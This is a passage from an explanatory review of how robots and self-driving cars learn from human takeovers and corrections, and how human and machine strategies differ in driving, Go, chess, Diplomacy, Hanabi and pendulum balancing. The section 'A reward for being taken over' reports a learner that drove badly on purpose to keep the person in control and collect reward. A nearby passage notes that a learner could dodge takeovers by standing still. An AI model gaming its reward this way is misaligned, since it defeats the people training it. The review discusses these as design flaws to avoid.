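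In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides when to take over. The learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner. The software records only the person's actions during these recoveries and adds them to the original demonstrations. The learner gets examples of both normal driving and recovery from unsafe situations, all recorded while the person was driving a car that responded to their actions.

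Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. Each learner started from 10,000 recorded actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became erratic in the later rounds, when the person controlled the car less often.

The HG-DAgger researchers also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Over the first 5,000 test samples, the behaviour-cloning policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy had no road departures or collisions. The researchers say these counts are too small for firm conclusions. The HG-DAgger policy's steering angles were also 21% closer to the human driver's than the DAgger policy's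 were, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions.

The researchers also used the timing of takeovers to set a threshold for the learner's uncertainty. The learner was a group of networks, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by the spread of the networks' outputs. They recorded this value at each takeover, and the threshold was the average of the last quarter of the recorded values. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often when it started from a situation above the threshold as when it started from one below it.

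### Proxy Value Propagation

HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did by itself, along with the action that the person overrode. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use both. Their method, PVP, which they first presented in 2023, keeps two data stores:

- The novice store holds steps on which the learner acted freely: the situation, the learner's action and the situation that followed.
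- The human store holds steps on which the person was in control. It also records the action the learner would have taken, which the car did not carry out.

The software then trains an action-value function, Q, without any reward. For each step in the human store, it pushes the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1 by reducing

(Q(*s*, *a*ₚ) − 1)² + (Q(*s*, *a*ₗ) + 1)²

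where *a*ₚ is the person's action and *a*ₗ is the learner's.

Most of the driving has no label, so the software also spreads these values backwards in time. Ordinary reinforcement learning moves the value of an action towards the reward it brought plus γ times the value of the best action in the next situation. Peng and colleagues drop the reward:

Q(*s*, *a*) → γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in it. They apply this rule to both stores. With γ = 0.99, a step just before an action worth 1 gets a value of 0.99. A step ten places before that action gets 0.90, and one a hundred places before it gets 0.37. The −1 labels spread less, because the rule uses only the value of the best next action, and a rejected action is rarely the best. Without any labels, a value of zero everywhere would satisfy the rule, so all the guidance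 comes from the takeovers.

The learner picks the action with the highest value. As it improves, takeovers become rare, and data from its own driving far outnumbers the human data. In early experiments with an older method, cars sometimes lost the ability to pull away at the start of a trip, because each demonstration of it lasted only a moment. PVP therefore draws half of every training batch from the human data and half from the learner's own.

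#### A reward for being taken over

A simpler design would give the learner a reward of +1 for each of the person's actions and −1 for each action the person overrode. It fails because the usual update depends on what happened after an action. The car never carried out the overridden action, so the outcome is unknown, and the software cannot calculate the penalty and is left with only the +1.

If a takeover lasts 20 steps and each step earns one point, a car earns 20 points by swerving towards the kerb and none by driving well. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that the learner behaved badly all the time because this kept the person in control. It learned nothing useful, however much the person helped. PVP avoids this by comparing two actions in the same situation. It assigns −1 to the swerve that prompts the takeover and gives no reward for the takeover itself.

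#### Results in three driving simulators

Peng and colleagues tested PVP in MetaDrive, which generates new roads with heavy traffic; in CARLA, a simulated town; and in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The table compares PVP with HG-DAgger and with TD3, a standard reinforcement learner that trained on the simulator's own reward. PVP is a modified version of TD3.

| Simulator | Method | Training steps | Steps under human control | Success rate |
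|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, keyboard | PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 86% |
| | HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 4.5% |
| | TD3 | 1,000,000 | none | 70% |
| CARLA | PVP | 24,000 | 6,600 | 73% |
| | HG-DAgger | 24,000 | 6,800 | 47% |
| | TD3 | 1,000,000 | none | 0% |

People who drove in MetaDrive themselves succeeded 97% of the time. During training, HG-DAgger had 56 crashes, PVP about 77 and TD3 about 1,740. In Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned its routes in 16 minutes and 20,000 steps, and a person controlled 1,200 of those steps. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to do about as well.

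Removing parts of the method shows where the gains came from. Without the backward spread of values, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%. In CARLA, the car completed 92% of its route on average with the full method, 71% without the novice store and 62% without balanced batches.

Five college students with driving licences also rated the methods from 1 to 5. PVP scored 4.8 for following their intentions, 4.8 for performance and 4.7 for ease, where 5 meant relaxed. HG-DAgger scored 3.0, 2.2 and 3.2. A third method, which gives extra weight to the takeovers it copies, scored 4.5 for ease. The students found jerky, unpredictable driving especially tiring. When the researchers added randomness to PVP's actions, people struggled to respond to sudden turns towards the roadside, and success in CARLA fell to 20%.

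### Training a real vehicle

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, applied this approach on real roads with a method called H-DSAC. It keeps PVP's two stores and labels, but represents each action's value with a bell curve instead of a single number. The centre of the curve is the expected value, and its width shows how much the outcome could vary. Training shifts the curve for the person's action towards a spike at +1 and the curve for the overridden action towards a spike at −1.

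In MetaDrive, H-DSAC reached a success rate of 83% after 50,000 steps, 14,800 of them under human control. PVP reached 80% in the same tests, but the difference was within the variation between runs. H-DSAC had a clearer advantage in crashes, averaging 0.31 per trip compared with 0.65 for PVP. H-DSAC deliberately varies its actions during training, so the trouble Peng and colleagues had with random actions may depend on how an algorithm adds randomness.

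Rival methods did much better here than in the PVP experiments. With a similar amount of human driving, HG-DAgger succeeded 30% of the time in MetaDrive, compared with 4.5% before. The two teams used different numbers of training roads and different trainers. PVP beat HG-DAgger in both studies, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

For the real-world test, the researchers trained an unmanned vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. The policy received the vehicle's speed and position in the lane, 240 distance readings, and the next 30 checkpoints on the route with instructions such as "turn left". It chose a steering angle and an acceleration ten times a second. The driver could take over with a button, the wheel or the pedals.

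Training ran for 100,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that is about 2.8 hours of driving, although Li and colleagues report about two hours. The vehicle began with no skill, so for the first 10,000 steps it moved almost at random and the driver took over constantly. Takeovers then fell as the vehicle learned to drive straight, rose again at around 50,000 steps when it met more pedestrians and traffic, and fell again by 60,000. By 80,000 steps, it could complete the route alone.

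In later tests, the vehicle drove the training route and a second route on the same campus, stopped for a pedestrian and crossed a busy junction. These runs show that a person can train a real vehicle in an afternoon to follow a route, but Li and colleagues give no success rate for them, so the 83% applies only to the simulator.

### Late and missed takeovers

Reaction time alone casts doubt on Peng and colleagues' assumption that the person accepts the car's driving whenever they don't take over. If a person needs half a second to respond and the car makes ten decisions a second, the novice store receives five bad decisions before each takeover. PVP doesn't correct for this delay, and the backward spread of values can make the problem worse. Once the learner has learned the person's correction, the best action at the moment of takeover is worth about +1, so the bad decision just before it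 gets a value of about 0.99.

Peng and colleagues avoided the problem in a slow grid-based puzzle by showing the learner's intended action so that the person could stop it in advance, but driving is too fast for this. Kelly and colleagues likewise warn that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which people cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

A person can also fail to act at all. Peng and colleagues derived a limit on the number of bad actions during training, with later ones counting for less:

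expected bad actions ≤ (*m* + *bp*) / (1 − γ)

Here *m* is the share of steps on which the learner does something bad and nobody corrects it, *b* is the share of the person's own actions that are bad, and *p* is the share of steps under the person's control. With *m* = 0.01, *b* = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 3 early in training, when the person controls 40% of the steps, and missed takeovers account for a third of it. Later, when the person controls 5%, the limit falls to 1.25, and missed takeovers account for four-fifths of it. If the person's attention also slips and *m* rises to 0.03, the limit becomes 3.25, higher than at the start.

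By itself, a falling takeover rate is therefore weak evidence that the learner has improved, because the person may instead have grown tired or got used to driving that once seemed alarming. The studies above all used people whose only job was to watch. Ordinary drivers and remote staff, whose takeovers a later section discusses, often have less reason to pay attention.

One alternative is to let software decide when the person takes over. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, use a weighted score that rises as the car gets too close to an obstacle, leaves its intended path or moves away from its expected state. When the score passes a threshold, the person's action overrides the machine's. The rule does not depend on a person staying alert, but it can detect only the kinds of trouble its designers put into the formula.

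### Imperfect corrections

In Shi and colleagues' study, people drove with a keyboard, and the dataset records each of their corrections as the "optimal" action. Training on these corrections raised the driving scores of three existing systems in CARLA by 47%, 32% and 32%. The corrections were clearly better than what those systems had been doing, but not necessarily optimal.

The type of controller a person uses can make their corrections worse. Peng and colleagues noticed that people tended to push a gamepad's stick all the way but moved a steering wheel more gently. HACO, an earlier takeover method that puts no upper limit on the value of the person's actions, learned these extremes. In MetaDrive, it succeeded 36% of the time with a wheel, 14% with a keyboard and never with a gamepad. PVP, which limits its labels to between −1 and +1, succeeded 81%, 86% and 92% of the time, respectively.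 Limiting the values protects the learner from exaggerated actions but doesn't help when the person turns the wrong way, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor demonstrations damage PVP's learning.

#### Learning from the timing alone

A takeover shows that something was going wrong, even if the person then handles it badly. RLIF (Jianlan Luo and colleagues, 2024) relies on this. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), RLIF gives the learner a negative reward at the start of each takeover and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner isn't trying to copy the person's actions, so they don't need to be close to the best ones.

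This reverses the sign of the reward that failed in the PVP experiment, so the learner now gains by avoiding takeovers. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier decisions. If a takeover gives a reward of −1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the learner's usual behaviour leads to that takeover, a decision made five steps earlier has a value of about −0.95. A late human reaction therefore does less harm than under PVP.

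Treating each takeover as a penalty makes learning depend more on good timing. A nervous person might take over when the car is driving well, which penalizes good driving, and an inattentive person might not take over when it is driving badly. The learner could also avoid every takeover by standing still, unless the person takes over for that too or the task has its own reward.

#### Limiting a weak teacher's influence

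Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, keep the person's action but let the learner outgrow it. Their robot arm receives a reward of 1 when it completes a task, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses this to estimate action values. Whenever a person takes over, a second training signal pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the overridden one. A "gate" between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the pull. During training, the gate's target is

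1 / (1 + e^−(Q(*s*, *a*ₚ) − Q(*s*, *a*ₗ)))

where *a*ₗ is now the action that the current policy would choose. If the person's action is worth 2 more than the learner's, the target is 0.88. If they are worth the same, it is 0.5, and if the learner's is worth 2 more, it is 0.12. In situations where nobody took over, training pushes the gate towards zero, so silence does not count as approval.

The researchers tested this with three tasks: pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. The finished policies succeeded 100%, 70% and 68% of the time, compared with 64%, 26% and 12% for HG-DAgger. When the researchers fixed the gate at 0.5, the success rate on the bell task fell to 76%.

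In another test, on the sandbag task, the operator gave deliberately crude corrections that moved the arm away from danger but not towards the goal. OHP-RL's gate reduced the effect of these poor corrections but did not remove it. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of SILRI, which imitates the operator more closely, fell from 66% to 30%.

The gate relies on the learner's own value estimates, which are unreliable when success is rare. The software may then give too little weight to a good correction or too much to a bad one. Mo and colleagues found that tasks were easier to learn when success was easy to recognise.

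| Method | Person's action | Overridden action | Steps without a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copied | Ignored | Ignored |
| PVP | Value of +1 | Value of −1 | Inherit values from later steps |
| RLIF | Ordinary experience | Penalty at the start of the takeover | Ordinary experience |
| OHP-RL | Pulls the policy, if the gate is open | Pushes the policy away, if the gate is open | Ordinary experience; gate near zero |

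### Machines that intervene

Much of an operator's work in robot training is dull. The operator has to move a robot that is in no danger but is making no progress, such as one that keeps nudging a memory module against the edge of its slot. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that handles many of these cases without a person.

The system estimates how close the robot is to success as a value, *V*, between 0 and 1. It compares the recent rise in *V* with an expected rate of progress, adds up the shortfall over a short window and multiplies the total by 1 − *V*. A brief dip, which is normal when a robot adjusts its grip, has little effect on the total. A robot that has stalled at *V* = 0.3 gets seven times the risk score of one that has stalled in the same way at 0.9. When the predicted risk is high enough, the system searches its memory for a similar failure that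 ended well and steers the robot towards the state that followed.

Deng and colleagues compared this system with HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrects the robot throughout reinforcement learning. Over five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the system raised average success from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The gain in success is about seven extra successes in 100 trials, 20 per task, so the reduction in human effort is the stronger result. The system can step in too early or too late if its estimate of progress is wrong, and it is less reliable with failures unlike any in its memory.

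UniIntervene fixes its rules for intervening before training starts, although the robot needs less help as it improves. Its successor, Lin and colleagues' UniIntervene++, learns during training when to help. It chooses among three controllers: the policy that is still learning, a controller that steers back to the path of a successful demonstration, and a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. Each use of the last two carries a small penalty. At intervals, the system also makes the learning policy work without help, and it lengthens these trials after repeated success. Without them, a reliable helper could stay in control and hide the policy's improvement.

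On a partly different set of five tasks, UniIntervene++ averaged 90% success, compared with 84% for both HIL-SERL and UniIntervene. A person controlled 0.77% of the training steps with UniIntervene++, compared with 54% with HIL-SERL and 19% with UniIntervene. In a task that involved moving a ring, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

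People still supplied much of the help, but they did so in advance, by building knowledge of the task into a planning program that largely replaced the operator's corrections. Across the five tasks, some form of assistance controlled 56% of the training steps, and nearly all of it was automatic. When the researchers removed the planning program from two of the tasks, success fell to zero in both.

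The person still steps in to stop unsafe movements, mostly early in training, when the policy is least predictable. These interventions average 0.77% of steps, or about one in 130. Later in training, an operator may still have to catch a dangerous movement within a second after watching for a long time without having to act, when people are most likely to miss it.

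## What makes human and machine strategies differ or come together

Feedback can make a machine better at a task without making it approach the task as a person would. Human and machine strategies differ because the two may have different objectives, receive different information, work under different limits or have learned from different situations. Any one of these can lead to different strategies, even when the person and the machine score equally well.

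### Four sources of difference

A machine's goal is whatever its reward and training method favour, which may not be what a person wants. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play, in which a learner practises among copies of itself. A car earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward had no term for speed, but reinforcement learning makes later rewards count for less. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each step (γ = 0.99), arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. The cars rushed, taking 38 steps on average, whereas human drivers usually want to arrive on time, not as early as possible. Cars that the researchers also trained to stay close to human driving took 64 steps.

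Among recorded human traffic, both kinds of car completed about 97% of their trips safely, so the success rate alone would not distinguish them. Designers can make the machine's goals match people's by adding the missing preferences to the reward, but this is laborious. An earlier driving system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine separately tuned reward terms.

Humans and machines can also differ in what they perceive. The simulated cars received the positions of road users within 50 metres and of nearby road edges and lanes, but a human driver also notices where a pedestrian is looking. A machine that misses such a cue can match a person until the cue matters, like the pole-balancing copy that responded only to the lean. Giving both the same information makes a shared strategy possible, but they may still rely on different parts of it.

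Human and machine strategies can differ because people and machines have different limits, including delay, noise, memory and computation. At 15 metres per second, a driver who needs a second to react travels 15 metres before braking, while a machine that reacts in a tenth of a second travels 1.5 metres. Both can avoid crashes, but only the machine can follow closely and still avoid them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, warn that cars trained among copies of themselves may drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. Someone whose hand shakes also needs a wider margin, and someone who can plan only a few moves ahead needs rules of thumb. To bring the strategies closer, designers can add human-like delays and noise to the machine, or give the person a tool that eases the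 limit, such as a display of where the car will be in two seconds.

Practice matters most when several strategies work equally well. Cars trained by self-play could settle on either side of the road, and both choices are equally safe until cars that keep left meet cars that keep right. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) gives an example with three policies that are all optimal when paired with copies of themselves, although one is clearly easier for people to work with. Partners can develop shared conventions by practising together or by having the conventions explained. In the same work, people coordinated much better with a machine in the card game Hanabi when they knew the verbal instruction that had guided its training.

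### The example of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and compete to control more of it. Human and machine players have the same goal, and the whole board is visible to both, so differences in their play come mainly from their limits and practice.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely through self-play, starting from random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions had started with thousands of human games. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds before each move, a scale of practice and calculation that no person could match.

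In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked how often AlphaGo Zero played joseki, the standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board. It rediscovered five that professionals commonly use. Since it had no human games to copy, the rules of Go must favour those sequences, at least at some level of skill. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later abandoned this for a previously unknown variation. Human beginners learn early about ladders, repetitive capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

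The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It matched 54.3% of professionals' moves in a test set, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours, so at some point that day the two were equally strong but had different strategies.

The self-taught network nevertheless predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. It could judge human positions well without choosing human moves. A larger version, trained for 40 days, matched 51.3% of professional moves, so a stronger network does not always play less like humans.

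### Copying actions and inferring goals

The most direct way to make a machine act more like a person is to train it to copy the person's actions. Besides the compounding errors described earlier, this approach has trouble reproducing deliberate planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that Maia, a set of networks trained to copy chess players of different ratings, falls further behind the players it copies at higher ratings. A network that picks a move in one pass can miss a tactic that a strong player finds by looking ahead.

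In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine tries to infer a person's goal by looking for a reward that would explain their behaviour. It can then pursue that reward in situations the person never demonstrated.

Suppose a driver passing a parked car can leave a narrow gap or a wide one, and the wide gap takes two seconds longer. If the driver cares only about time, the narrow gap has a value of 0 and the wide one −2. If the driver also values the extra room at 3, the wide gap has a value of 1. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the driver's choices, the driver leaves a wide gap 12% of the time under the first goal and 73% of the time under the second. If the two goals seem equally likely beforehand, the second has a probability of over 99% after three wide gaps in a row.

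This conclusion depends on the model of the driver's limits. A driver who cares only about time but cannot steer precisely enough for the narrow gap would also leave a wide one. A machine that treated this limit as a preference would leave more room than it needs. Cornelisse and Vinitsky add that it is not entirely clear what reward function corresponds to human driving.

### Seeking reward while staying close to people

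A third approach combines reward with imitation. The machine first learns a human policy from recordings, called the anchor, and then seeks reward while paying a penalty for moving away from it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, give the rule in this form:

P(*a*) ∝ h(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/*k*)

Here h(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose action *a*, Q(*a*) is the action's value, and *k* sets how closely the machine follows human habits. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the software divides the results by their sum to get probabilities.

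Suppose people choose a familiar action 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time. The familiar action has a value of 0 and the better one has a value of 1.

| Action | Human probability | Value | *k* = 10 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Better but rarer | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

At *k* = 1, for example, the better action gets a weight of 0.1 × e¹, or 0.27, against 0.9 for the familiar one. Its probability is 0.27 divided by the total of 1.17, or 0.23. The two actions become equally likely when *k* is about 0.46.

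The rule gives the policy that maximises

expected value − *k* × KL(P, h)

where KL(P, h), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all actions of P(*a*) × log(P(*a*)/h(*a*)). It is zero when the machine's probabilities equal the person's and grows as they separate. At *k* = 0.25, copying the person earns 0.10 with no penalty. Always choosing the better action earns 1 but costs 0.58, leaving 0.42. The mixture in the table earns 0.86 and costs 0.40, leaving 0.46, which is the best possible total.

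If two actions have equal values, the exponential terms cancel and the human proportions remain, whatever *k* is. If 90% of people keep right and both sides are equally safe, the machine will keep right 90% of the time. Human data therefore determines the conventions when the reward doesn't favor one over another. But if the human model used as the anchor gives an action zero probability, the machine will never discover it, however good it is.

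### Tests in games

Jacob and colleagues tested this approach in chess and Go with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating possible continuations. A setting called *c* controls how strongly the human model guides the search. This method approximates the rule, but with the divergence measured in the opposite direction. The table shows how often the program's preferred move matched the move a person had played.

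| Players predicted | Copying alone | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the program stronger and slightly more human-like. At some settings, it won over 90% of its games against a network trained to copy human moves, and it still predicted human moves better than that network did. With less human guidance, its predictions became worse than the network's. Search improved predictions most for stronger players, perhaps because they plan further ahead. It supplied some of the planning that the copying network had missed.

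The researchers applied the exponential rule more directly in a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. In this board game, seven players move at the same time and need one another's support to win. With *k* = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as copying did and scored 1.4 times as much. With *k* = 0.001, it stayed slightly closer to human play than a search with no human anchor, which raised its score by about 5% and made it about 6% better at predicting human moves.

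*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to self-play and tested it in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, so an average player would score about 14%. Two anchored programs scored 27% and 26%, while DORA, trained by self-play without human data, scored 13%. The anchored programs' lead over DORA is large, but the margins of error are too wide to show that they beat the best people. Even a program that began with a human policy moved away from human play during self-play if there was no continuing penalty.

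In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must coordinate using a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues tested an anchored program with 56 people of varying skill. Pairs that included the program averaged 17.2 points out of 25, compared with 14.5 when the same people played with human experts they didn't know. An unanchored program, trained to work well with a copy of human play, averaged 16.7, which was not significantly different from the anchored program's score. In repeated games with experts, the anchored program averaged 22.2 and the unanchored one 21.2, which was also not a clearly significant difference. The evidence that machines should account for human habits is therefore stronger than the evidence that they should also act like people.

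Hu and colleagues built their anchor using about 240,000 human games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) also used Hanabi, with programs trained on human games in place of human players, and reports that learning to coordinate from limited human data still requires better methods.

### Tests in simulated traffic

Driving may need much less human data. Cornelisse and Vinitsky built their anchor from 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes of driving. They then trained cars by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and a small penalty for departing from the anchor. The penalty uses a divergence in the opposite direction from the exponential rule, but it also balances reward against closeness to the anchor. The table gives results on the 200 training scenes. In the tests for the last column, one car used the policy and the others repeated recorded human movements.

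| Policy | Reached destination | Collided | Distance from human path | Collided among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying alone | 50% | 14% | 0.31 | 12% |
| Self-play alone | 93% | 4% | 1.32 | 24% |
| Anchored self-play | 93% | 3% | 0.54 | 10% |

With the penalty, the cars stayed about 60% closer to the human path and reached their destinations just as often. Self-play with and without the penalty had similar reward curves during training, although the cars drove very differently. In 10,000 new scenes with recorded drivers, the penalty reduced collisions from 27% to 15%. Recorded drivers can't swerve or brake in response, so some of these collisions might not happen with real people.

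The anchor drove poorly, but reinforcement learning corrected many of its faults. Still, cars left the road more often when the researchers increased the penalty, which shows that the cars were copying some of the anchor's bad actions.

In a 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues combined 30 minutes of human data with about 60 years of simulated driving. Among recorded drivers, the share of trips in which the car caused a collision fell from 2.1% with self-play alone to 0.7% with the human data, but the share in which it left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. With only ten minutes of human data, safe completion fell from 97% to 94%.

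A standard measure of realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. A system trained mainly by imitation, on 52 days of human driving, scored 0.755 but caused collisions in 1.6% of trips, so the most human-like driving was not the safest. In the 200 hardest scenes, anchored cars caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time. The researchers have not tested these cars on real roads.

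### When the person changes

People can also adopt a machine's strategy. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, studied this by giving 1,155 people a puzzle. Players made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes, and each link added or subtracted points. The best links added 400, but a player had to accept at least three losses of 50 to reach them. Three losses followed by seven of the best links gave 2,650 points. A player who always took the largest immediate gain could score at most 2,000.

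The machines were reinforcement learners that, like the human players, were shown only the links leading from their current position. They trained for 20,000 rounds on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. In the same time, the first human players played six networks.

The researchers created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines took three places in the first generation. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched and repeated that player's moves, and then tried the same network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Part of each person's bonus depended on how well the players who learned from them did.

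Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In nine of the 15 populations that had included machines, people in every later generation used it. In the other six, people learned it but did not pass it on to the last generation. Most players chose the highest scorer as their teacher, and 90% of the second generation chose a machine.

The researchers measured similarity by comparing each human move with the move most of the machines would have made in the same position. The odds of a match were about 3.1 times as high as in the all-human populations in the second generation, and about 1.9 times as high by the last. If half the moves matched in the all-human populations, those odds would mean match rates of 76% and 66%. The advantage in points also shrank, from about 405 to 229, so people kept much, but not all, of what they had learned from the machines.

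Around 30–50% of the people in each generation of these populations also wrote that they were accepting losses on purpose. They had learned a reason they could apply to new networks, rather than only imitating moves. But the result depended on the puzzle's design. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies without help and could not learn ones that needed long, exact sequences. Machines are most likely to change human strategies when the better strategy is hard to find, easy to learn and visibly successful.

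### Adapting to each other

When two partners must act together, each may be waiting for the other to change. Nikolaidis and colleagues model this with a joint task that can be done in two ways, such as turning a table clockwise or anticlockwise while carrying it. In the version in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person who disagrees with the robot switches to the robot's way at the next step with probability α, called adaptability. The person never switches at α = 0 and almost always does at α = 1. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) explains that the model bases the person's decisions only on the last few interactions because people have limited time and memory.

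Suppose the robot's way is worth 10, the person's way is worth 6, and each step of disagreement subtracts 1. On average, the person takes 1/α steps to switch. If α is 0.5, insisting loses 2 and leaves 8, so the robot should insist. If α is 0.2, insisting loses 5 and leaves 5, so it should give way. The robot can estimate α by insisting briefly and watching how the person responds. A robot that assumed an average α would insist too long with some people and give way too soon with others, which is one reason to adapt to individuals.

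### Agreeing on a poor strategy

Two partners can also agree on the worse way of turning the table. If the person won't switch, the robot should give way and accept 6 instead of 10, because that is the best result available with that person. But their agreement is not evidence that the person's way is better.

In the network puzzle, the machines first learned to take immediate gains, as most people did. If the researchers had stopped training then, people and machines would have used the same strategy, one that gave up hundreds of points. Most of the all-human populations kept using it for all five generations. People usually learned from the highest scorer, but nobody they could choose to learn from had found a better strategy.

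AlphaGo Zero's agreement with professionals on a corner sequence after 47 hours was also temporary. Agreement is better evidence when the person and the machine reach it independently, but they can still share a blind spot, such as a reluctance to accept early losses. An anchored machine's agreement is weaker evidence because its training rewards agreement. At *k* = 10 in the earlier example, it takes the familiar action 89% of the time even though it estimates that the other action has a higher value.

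## The disoriented balancing experiments

Mannan and colleagues studied machine advice in the task of balancing a simulated pendulum. The machine reads the pendulum's exact angle and speed. The person can see roughly how fast it is turning but not how far it leans, so they need help but are a poor judge of whether the help is right.

### The task

The pendulum stands on its pivot and can fall to the left or right. If θ is its angle from upright in degrees, then

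acceleration = 600 × sin θ degrees per second, per second

This comes to about 63 at a lean of 6° and 300 at 30°, so a large lean is much harder to recover from than a small one. An uncorrected small lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. A pendulum falling from near upright takes just over 0.4 seconds to go from 15° to 60°, where the researchers count a crash and reset it.

The person steers with a joystick while watching a circle of dots turn on a screen. Between frames, half the dots turn together and the other half jump at random. *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* explains that people can tell from this display how fast they are moving but struggle to tell how far they have fallen. Pilots can lose the same information when they cannot see the horizon and their sense of gravity misleads them. This is one form of spatial disorientation, a leading cause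 of fatal aircraft accidents.

The screen version copies a physical one called the multi-axis rotation system, or MARS. A blindfolded person is strapped into a device that tips like the pendulum and steers it with a joystick. In the disorienting version, the person lies on their back, so rolling left or right does not change how gravity pulls on their body. In earlier tests, 90% of people reported feeling disoriented, all of them drifted away from the balance point, and practice helped very little.

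Most of the human data for the later experiments came from the MARS recordings, in which 34 adults each balanced for 40 trials of 100 seconds, about 38 hours across all participants. Researchers had already sorted them into Good, Medium and Bad groups, using measures such as how often they crashed and how much they swung.

### Brief taps and long pushes

Mannan and colleagues trained some models by reinforcement learning in a simulator with the same physics, and others to copy the joystick movements in the MARS recordings. The standard models trained in the simulator learned to turn the pendulum straight to upright and hold it there, whereas skilled people let it drift a little and corrected it with small, brief joystick deflections.

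Reaction time probably explains much of the difference. A person who keeps the stick deflected has to decide when to let go, and a small lean can more than triple in the 0.4 seconds this takes. A brief tap limits the error from bad timing and lets the person see its effect before acting again. A machine with no delay can make a long push and stop it at the right moment.

The reward also gave the machine little reason to push gently. In the larger of the two 2024 studies, it paid no penalty while the pendulum was within 30° of upright. Beyond that, the penalty at each step was

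θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.01*d*²

where ω is the pendulum's speed and *d* is the joystick's deflection, from −1 to 1. With angles in radians, a lean of 40° adds 0.49 to the penalty and a full deflection adds only 0.01.

The human-trained model predicted a person's joystick movements with an error of 0.013, compared with 0.803 for the other kind of model. This gap overstates the human-trained model's advantage, because its input included the person's recent joystick positions. The stick usually moves very little between readings taken 50 times a second, so repeating the last reading would be a good prediction.

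The physics-trained model also had to respond to leans that a person had got into. *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks* (Mannan, 2026) reports that when a model of this type balanced alone, its deflections averaged only 7% of the maximum. It makes long pushes mainly when the pendulum has already drifted. An adviser constantly has to deal with a drifted pendulum, so the difference still matters for advice.

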